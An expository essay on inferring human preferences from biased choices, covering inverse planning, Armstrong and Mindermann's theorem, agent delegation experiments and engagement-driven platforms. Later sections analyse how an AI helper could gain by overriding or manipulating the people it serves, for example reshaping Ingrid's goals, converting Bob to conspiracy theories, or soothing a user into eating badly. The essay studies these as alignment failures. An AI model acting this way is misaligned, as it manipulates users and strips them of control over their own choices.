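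In the main example, someone sets off towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If she made no mistakes, she would have gone to a nearer branch of the doughnut shop if she preferred doughnuts, or walked past this one if she preferred the café. The program can explain her route by temptation. Suppose she divides the value of anything by one plus the number of minutes until she gets it. The nearest doughnut shop is 3 minutes away, the one on her route is 4 minutes away, and the café is 5 minutes away. A doughnut is worth 10 to her and a meal at the café 18. At the start she compares 10/4 = 2.5 for the nearest doughnut with 18/6 = 3 for the café, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the doughnut shop on her route, she compares 10 for a doughnut now with 18/2 = 9 for the café a minute later, so she goes in.

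An observer who knew how she discounts could infer from this one walk that the café is worth more than 15 to her but no more than 20. She would not have set off for it if it were worth less, and she would have walked past the shop if it were worth more.

Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. When 50 people saw someone choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, 54% thought the person preferred the café. The program gave that preference a probability of 59%. The margin of error on the human figure was 7 points, so the true split may have been even. But a method that simply counts choices would have inferred a preference for the doughnut shop.

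In another experiment, people who knew nothing about the walker's beliefs wrote their own explanations. They suggested, for example, that he didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop, or that he liked the second one better. The program also ranked such explanations above temptation. Many explanations can fit a single walk, and the program's advantage is that it keeps several of them as possibilities.

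However, Evans and colleagues built the program to treat the values before discounting as the person's preferences and the discounting as her bias. Bernheim would object that her walk fits other ways of separating preferences from bias just as well. Agreement with human judges doesn't answer this objection, because the judges may be making the same assumption. Evans and colleagues list finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority for later work.

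Their program also considers only the biases that its designers thought of. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of what can go wrong. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting to need two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. A system that looks only for excessive focus on the short term might conclude that she enjoys writing all night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

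Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner with a neural network. They simulated twelve kinds of people moving around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had a positive or negative reward. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, overconfident or too cautious, and half of them also chose partly at random. The program inferred the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations, then planned its own route using the inferred rewards. The table shows how much of the possible reward it earned on average, and how well it predicted the moves of a flawless person on new grids.

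| What the program assumed | Share of possible reward earned | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People are flawless | 67% | 61% |
| People choose noisily but have no other bias | 80% | 60% |
| Nothing about biases, but it knew the rewards in 7,000 of the demonstrations | 90% | 62% |
| People are close to flawless, with biases to be learned | 86% | 64% |
| Nothing about the planner or the rewards | 3% | 72% |

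Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect the result in the last row. The program that assumed nothing was the best at predicting what people would do, but it could infer almost nothing about what they wanted. Shah and colleagues had already assumed that people plan in the same way on similar grids, but they note that this doesn't rule out everyone trying to earn as little as possible. The program needed either a starting point close to rationality or some cases in which it was given the goal.

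In a simulation, we can know as a matter of fact what the goal was in some cases. With real people, someone has to say what it was. We might feel sure that a chess player wants to win or that a driver wants to avoid a crash, but we would be relying on the same kind of judgement that the program was supposed to learn.

Shah and colleagues were disappointed with the practical results because their neural network planned less accurately than an exact method. When the simulated people were flawless, the program earned 98% of the possible reward with an exact planner and 87% with a planner learned from known rewards. When people were biased but not noisy, the exact planner still earned more, even though it wrongly assumed that they were flawless. Better neural networks than those of 2019 could change that comparison, but the program that assumed nothing would fail however good its network was.

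A bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer if the observer knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone next to a hole, with one reward above it and another below. A rational person moves away from the hole regardless of which reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't show which she prefers. An optimist ignores the danger and heads for the larger reward.

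Methods published in 2026, such as those of Kim and colleagues and of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, also rely on assumptions about how well people choose, though often weaker ones. Behaviour alone can't establish these assumptions, because a person who always pursues the opposite of what she wants would violate them while behaving exactly like someone who satisfies them.

### How much a slightly wrong model matters

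No model of a person is exactly right, so an observer needs to know how much a small error in the model can distort the preferences he infers. The ship's captain who takes an easier route because he is tired shows that the distortion can remain even with unlimited data. Çelikok and colleagues describe him as having to make a mental effort whenever he departs from his easiest habits. They cite a proof that no ordinary reward function can always reproduce the behaviour of agents with goals of this general kind. An observer who assumes that the captain is flawless may therefore be unable to fix his model by adjusting how much the captain values each port.

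In other cases the effect depends on what the observer wants to know. Suppose a diner chooses noisily, so that the difference in value between fruit and cake is the natural logarithm of the odds that she takes the fruit. If fruit is worth 10 more to her, she would take cake about once in 22,000 lunches. But if at one lunch in a hundred she isn't paying attention and picks a dessert at random, she will take cake about once in 200 lunches, and an observer who ignores her lapses will infer a difference of only 5.3. If the true difference is 1, the same lapses hardly change his estimate, which will be 0.99.

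In both cases he still gets the order right. The error doesn't matter to an observer who only wants to know which dessert she likes better, but it may matter to one who has to weigh her preference for fruit against its price.

A small error about the frame's effect can reverse the inferred order when two options are close and the frame has a strong effect. Suppose Mira becomes less predictable and now takes the cake at 80% of lunches when it comes first and at 30% when the fruit comes first. The log odds of her taking cake are 1.39 and −0.85. If coming first adds the same bonus to either dessert, the bonus cancels out when the director averages the two numbers, and cake is worth 0.27 more to her than fruit. But her choices fit a second model just as perfectly. In that model, cake is especially tempting up close, so coming first adds 0.6 more to cake than to fruit, and fruit is worth 0.03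 more to her than cake.

Wang and colleagues (2026) made the equal-bonus assumption when they corrected language models' choices for task order. The assumption is natural and probably does little harm when a model strongly prefers one task, but it could determine which of two nearly tied tasks ranks higher.

Skalse and Abate give limits on how far real behaviour can safely depart from a standard model. These limits help an observer who already knows roughly how wrong his model is, but he can't measure that error without knowing the person's true planner. Shah and colleagues warn that a wrong model of human bias can lead to arbitrarily bad results.

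### Whether the assumptions are normative

Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they express beliefs about which reward functions are more likely and about what counts as approximately rational. The belief that few people want to be in agony is an ordinary guess about human beings, and holding it doesn't require approving or disapproving of anyone. But saying that a rational person gives next year as much weight as today means setting a standard.

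Köszegi and Rabin say their approach respects people's own values because it infers those values from what people do. They admit in a note that their assumptions may involve value judgements, but reply that standard economic theory has the same problem. This is a fair reply to economists who think they make no such judgements, but it doesn't show that either approach can avoid them.

We can assess each assumption by asking what would make an observer give it up. One assumption is that a dollar is worth the same to the gambler whether the coin lands heads or tails. This is a factual claim about her. It would be false if she had a side bet with her brother, and the observer could look for one. The assumption that fruit eaters in a cafeteria resemble Mira is also factual, although it may be hard to check.

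The pregnant woman's case is partly a question of fact. Before labour, the observer could ask her how bad she expects the pain to be, then compare her answer with what she says during labour. If she badly underestimated the pain, she made her first choice on a false belief, and most people would give more weight to her later one. But if she predicted the pain accurately and changed her mind anyway, the observer may know every relevant fact about her and still have to decide whether to side with her original plan or her later choice, which looks like a fully normative decision.

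In *Libertarian Quasi-Paternalism*, Goldin also uses the word "paternalism" for the assumptions policymakers make about people's choices and preferences, not the content of the policy. For instance, he argues that to justify compulsory saving over a default by pointing to people's mistakes, a government has to believe that even the consistent choosers are systematically wrong.

If everyone made the same judgements, a system could copy them without settling which are factual. People often agree in their judgements of one another, but Armstrong and Mindermann also collect evidence of disagreement. In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about gambles like those that had troubled Leonard Savage. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and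 some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

People therefore seem to share enough assumptions to agree that someone who steps in front of a bus didn't want to be hit, but not enough to settle every case in which a person's own judgements conflict. The dispute over the word "normative" matters mainly in those cases. In other cases, an observer can treat his assumptions like any other theory about people, as long as he remembers that they didn't come from choices alone.

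### Assumptions that every view could accept

People who disagree about what a preference is could still accept some of these assumptions, though not always for the same reasons. One is that a choice based on a false belief about the options is poor evidence that the person wants what she got. Suppose Mira takes cake instead of fruit because the cake is wrongly labelled sugar-free. A behaviourist who follows Thoma would say that she chose what she took to be sugar-free cake. Bernheim would discard the choice if Mira would take the fruit after reading a correct label. Mentalists have always held that choices depend on beliefs, and Infante and colleagues accept that a customer who misreads a confusing tariff has made a mistake. Even an economist who trusts only choices could correct the label and see whether Mira chooses differently.

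Behaviourists and mentalists could probably also agree to presume that someone who understands her options and picks the same one in every frame is getting what she wants. Behaviourists accept this by definition, Bernheim and Thoma build it into their methods, and mentalists can accept it as a rule with exceptions. It must remain a presumption because, as Rubinstein and Salant point out, people can make the same mistake every time. The further assumption that people don't generally pursue the opposite of what they want rules out the negated pairs, and people are unlikely to reject it except to prove a theorem.

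With these assumptions, the director can conclude that Mira would rather have cake or fruit than stale bread. He can also correct a misleading label without worrying that he is imposing his own tastes. To rank the cake against the fruit, he would need to assume that the order of the desserts distracts her, which is disputed. A behaviourist may count the order as part of what she chooses, and Bernheim would want evidence that she had misunderstood something. A mentalist might change his mind about what she prefers after seeing her bets or learning how similar diners choose, but neither kind of evidence would persuade someone who thinks she has no preference until she reaches the counter.

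## Choosing on someone's behalf from inferred preferences

The director has to put one dessert first tomorrow, even if nobody can tell him which one Mira prefers. People who choose for others often avoid this question by choosing what they predict the other person would choose. If predicting her choice were enough, a helper could ignore Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because every compatible planner-reward pair predicts the same choices.

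### How well an AI agent can copy someone's choices

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people communicate their preferences to an AI agent better by describing them or by making choices. Descriptions often leave something out. A traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get a very long layover because she forgot to rule one out.

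In the experiment, 267 American adults each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, five were hard, and six tested for well-known inconsistencies in how people handle risk. Each person then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose between similar lotteries for her. She could look back at her choices while writing. She also decided whether an agent acting for her should receive her choices or her instructions. Finally, she chose from 13 new pairs herself, without knowing that the researchers would compare the agents' picks with hers. Her bonus depended on one lottery that a computer drew at random from her picks in this last round and the agents' picks, so she had reason to take every stage seriously.

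The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how often they picked what the person later picked.

| Basis for the prediction | Later choices matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of her choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote after seeing her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to her 13 choices | 75% |

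Choices worked slightly better than instructions. Two choices worked as well as the instructions, as long as they came from the hard pairs or the pairs that tested for inconsistencies. Ellis and Huang think people mainly have trouble putting their preferences into words, since the instructions Claude wrote did about as well as the choices. The results were similar with GPT-5.4, although the instructions it wrote did no better than people's. But an agent given no information about the person matched 65% of her choices, so the best method added only about ten percentage points.

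Results varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46% and instructions for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. Choices had the greatest advantage among people with inconsistent attitudes to risk. For example, someone might prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so expected utility theory implies that they should choose the same way in both. The researchers looked for up to four such inconsistencies in each person. Each one lowered the match by 4.1 points for instructions and 2.6 points for choices. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. When one agent did better than the other, only 56% had picked the better one, which is not reliably above chance.

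### What a match leaves out

The match rate counts every later choice as the right answer. If someone consistently misjudges small probabilities, an agent gets a higher match rate by copying her error than by correcting it. An agent that had learned from Leonard Savage's first answers would have taken the 10% chance of $2.5 million for him, a choice he called an error after picturing the tickets. Even an agent that matched every choice would know only the person's policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows from the start.

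The test also favours choices over words, because it uses choices to judge both. Suppose a woman writes "always take the higher average payment" and then takes a safer lottery. The test counts this against her instructions, whether she described her preferences badly or broke a rule she believes in. Ellis and Huang also gave agents both kinds of information. When the two favoured different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. The experiment doesn't show which model served people better. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her words and choices differ, for instance because she gives too much weight to the present.

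Copying someone's choices is still reasonable for a helper who saves her time on decisions she normally makes well. It is much less suitable when she wants help because she keeps making choices she regrets. It also fails when the helper controls the frame. The director can predict with certainty that Mira will take whichever dessert he puts first, but this gives him no reason to put either one first. Benkert and Netzer's condition for finding the best frame doesn't hold for her.

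### When longer visits make people worse off

Online platforms choose for millions of people, and they often treat time spent on a site as a sign of what a user wants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how this can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users. They compare the platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it, although the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

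In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. She looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. After each item there is a probability q that her reflective side still wants more. Once it has had enough, she tries to leave, but each item has a probability p of hooking her impulsive side and keeping her there for another. Let v be the average value of an item while she still wants more, and let 1 be the value of whatever else she could do with the time. If she visits at all, the averages are

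items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p).

The term p/(1 − p) is the number of items she views after she wants to stop. These items make the visit longer but reduce its benefit. Suppose v is 3.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
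| Harder still to put down | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Hardest to put down | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees the number of items but not the benefit, so it can't distinguish the second row from the third. In the last row, a visit would do her more harm than good, so she stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only p, the content that produces the longest visits leaves her with no net benefit, as in the fourth row. If the platform kept increasing p, her visits would grow steadily longer until she suddenly quit.

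Visits can also be longer because the content is less useful, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. But time spent is a good guide if no content is very hard to put down and all of it is about equally valuable. A platform can test this by surveying some users to see whether changes that lengthen visits also raise satisfaction.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence of such a gap on a real platform. Milli and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023, comparing the first ten tweets from the site's engagement-based ranking with the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed. The ranking favoured tweets expressing anger and hostility towards political opponents. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found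 that people spent more time on the site with this ranking, but the users in the study did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted led to less anger, but may also have shown users more views they already held.

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's actual preferences. This is a plausible normative assumption about someone who regrets her evening online. Bernheim would ask why the side that plans should always prevail over the side that enjoys itself, a question that a record of visits can't settle.

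### When a helper gains by changing the person

A helper trying to satisfy someone's preferences may also find it easier to change them. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a helper that can either leave a person alone or override her, through anything from manipulative advertising to drugs or brain surgery. If it overrides her, it picks a new reward function, which she then pursues perfectly.

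Suppose Ingrid faces a long series of choices. By the reward function she most likely has, she will score 10 in total if the helper leaves her alone, which is the most she could achieve. The helper could instead make her devote her life to drinking tap water. By her likely reward function that life is worth 6, but to someone who really wanted tap water it would be worth 100. The helper is 95% sure that overriding Ingrid wouldn't change what is good for her. It gives a 5% credence to the alternative, that whatever she pursues after being overridden is what she then wants. The expected scores are

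override: 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 6 = 10.7

leave alone: 10.

The helper therefore overrides Ingrid although it is 95% sure that this will make her worse off. With these numbers, it would leave her alone if its credence in the alternative were below about 4.3%. But the helper also chooses what she will pursue, so it can search for a goal that is very easy to satisfy and whose pursuit only slightly reduces her reward under her likely reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a huge reward outweighs its tiny probability.

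If Ingrid makes mistakes, the helper can gain points without gambling. Suppose she would score only 8 by herself. The helper can gain 2 points by turning her into a perfect maximiser of the reward function it already thinks she has. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, to best serve an irrational person's preferences, a robot would take control away from her.

Armstrong and Mindermann define an action as overriding a reward function if it puts the person in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret by that function. Making Ingrid crave tap water causes a regret of 4, so it would count as overriding if 4 is high enough. But the definition has no natural default, so a helper that fails to make an irrational person perfectly rational also overrides her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the formalism doesn't capture mental integrity or self-determination.

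One possible fix is to give Ingrid points for running her own life. If that is worth 1 point to her, the expected score for overriding falls to 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 5 = 9.75, and the helper leaves her alone. But if its credence in the alternative rises to 6%, the score returns to 10.7 and the helper overrides her again. People seem to want firmer protection. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 people in the United States and found that respondents would let AI agents do much of the work on a task but wanted to keep oversight, approval or the final decision.

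But Ingrid's behaviour before and after fits just as well with her being perfectly rational throughout and wanting whatever she pursues. If so, her regret is 0 and the helper has not overridden anything. A helper therefore needs a normative assumption even to recognise its own manipulation.

### Checking an assistant's recommendations

A user who keeps the final decision can at least compare an assistant's recommendations with what she wants. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) examine what this comparison can show when the assistant may misread the menu. In their example, a user asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation. The assistant defines economics more broadly than she does and recommends a paper from a political science journal.

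They first assume only that adding options to a menu never removes any from the assistant's version of it. This assumption is too weak to reveal the assistant's ranking. Suppose Tom likes cake best, then fruit, then stale bread. His assistant recommends cake whenever there is cake and fruit otherwise, even on a day when there is only bread. Whenever Tom has at least two of these to choose from, the assistant recommends what he would pick. But it may be overlooking the bread, which it could rank above everything else. If an update made it notice the bread, it might recommend bread every day.

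Tom could work out the whole ranking under a stronger condition, that the assistant's version of one menu contains its version of another only if the first menu really contains the second. Kops and Tsakas prove that the assistant's only possible error is then to swap labels consistently, for example by always reading "cake" as "fruit" and "fruit" as "cake". Tom can detect this by asking about one dessert at a time. If, in addition, reinterpreting an interpreted menu changes nothing, there are no swaps. The assistant then recommends only what is on the menu, and its recommendations satisfy the weak axiom.

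Even then, the recommendations follow the assistant's ranking, which may differ from Tom's. He can check by comparing the two rankings, but Mira can't if she has no ranking of her own. The proofs also assume that the assistant recommends whatever it ranks highest, so Tom must assume something about its planner, as the director does about Mira's.

### Preferences that change along the way

Except in the overriding example, the person's preferences have so far stayed the same while the helper acted. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant that aims to maximise her eventual satisfaction might calm her worries about her health, so that she ends up eating badly and feeling content.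 She would approve of the result, although it might have horrified her at the start.

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He loses 100 points by his own standards the first time, but he becomes a believer and gains 100 points each time after that. If the system adds up his satisfaction at each step and has more than two steps, it will convert him. If it goes by his initial preferences, it will leave him alone. But the same rule would keep feeding conspiracy theories to a man who already believed in them, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count, and find that each one either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that it often recommends doing nothing.

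Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that a helper can't avoid influencing what people want, because people form their preferences partly by interacting with the tools and people around them. They propose five limits on this influence. The helper should not:

- increase conflict between someone's short-term wants and her longer-term values;
- lead her somewhere she would reject on looking back;
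- change her preferences too far or too fast, compared with some baseline;
- make her factual beliefs less accurate;
- close off her options while it is unsure what she wants.

Suppose the director puts the fruit first every day for a year and Mira comes to love fruit. She would now take it at a round table, and she might thank him. If he had put the cake first, she might have come to love cake and thanked him for that. He therefore can't determine which order was right from her later approval, or from successfully predicting what she will choose next year. The limit on how far her preferences change might favour alternating the desserts, but only if he treats alternation as the baseline. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline open and accept that deciding which changes are improvements requires further normative commitments.

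### Advice for the director

All four views of preference can support correcting a misleading label, offering more than stale bread, and letting Mira reach past the first dessert. A behaviourist, however, also has to assume that she is better off with what she would choose. The table shows what each view implies about the order of the cake and the fruit.

| View | Which dessert to put first | Whether to look for more evidence | If a year of fruit makes her choose fruit everywhere |
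|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences are patterns in choice | Either, if "the first item" is what she prefers | No, once he knows her policy | Her preference has changed |
| Preferences are states of mind | The one she probably likes better | Yes | She may like fruit now, whatever she liked before |
| Welfare can be judged from choices alone | Either, unless she misunderstood something | Only about what she understood | Her earlier choices still count, so neither ranks higher |
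| There is often no settled preference | Either | Not if she has no ranking to find | He has helped to create her preference |

Three of the views let him choose the order on other grounds, such as cost. A mentalist should try to find out more, using methods for detecting mistakes, such as bets or comparisons with similar diners. Suppose this evidence makes him 60% confident that Mira likes fruit better, and that getting the wrong dessert gives her 1 point of regret. Her expected regret per lunch is 0.4 if he always puts the fruit first and 0.5 if he alternates, so he should put the fruit first. Finding out for certain would remove the remaining 0.4, if she has a preference to find.

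His decision doesn't have to depend on his view of preference, though. Hausman thinks preferences are mental, but he would put the fruit first because it is healthier, and someone with any of the other views could do the same. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument, that removing the effects of addiction or ignorance from people's preferences always requires judgements from outside those preferences about what counts as a distortion.

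The advice differs most if the director can change what Mira likes. Suppose cake is cheaper, and a month of advertising would make her crave it. On the behavioural view, she would then prefer cake and get it, so she would have no complaint based on her preferences. If she used to like fruit better, a mentalist could object on that ground, but would have to explain why her old taste should count for more than her new one. Bernheim would want to know whether the advertising had misled her. Someone who thinks she had no preference can't say that the director overrode one, but could still object to his deciding what she will come to want.

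*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have agreed on, instead of aiming to satisfy anyone's preferences. The director could do the same without knowing whether Mira prefers cake. He and his customers might agree that he may arrange the desserts however he likes but may not try to make anyone crave them.
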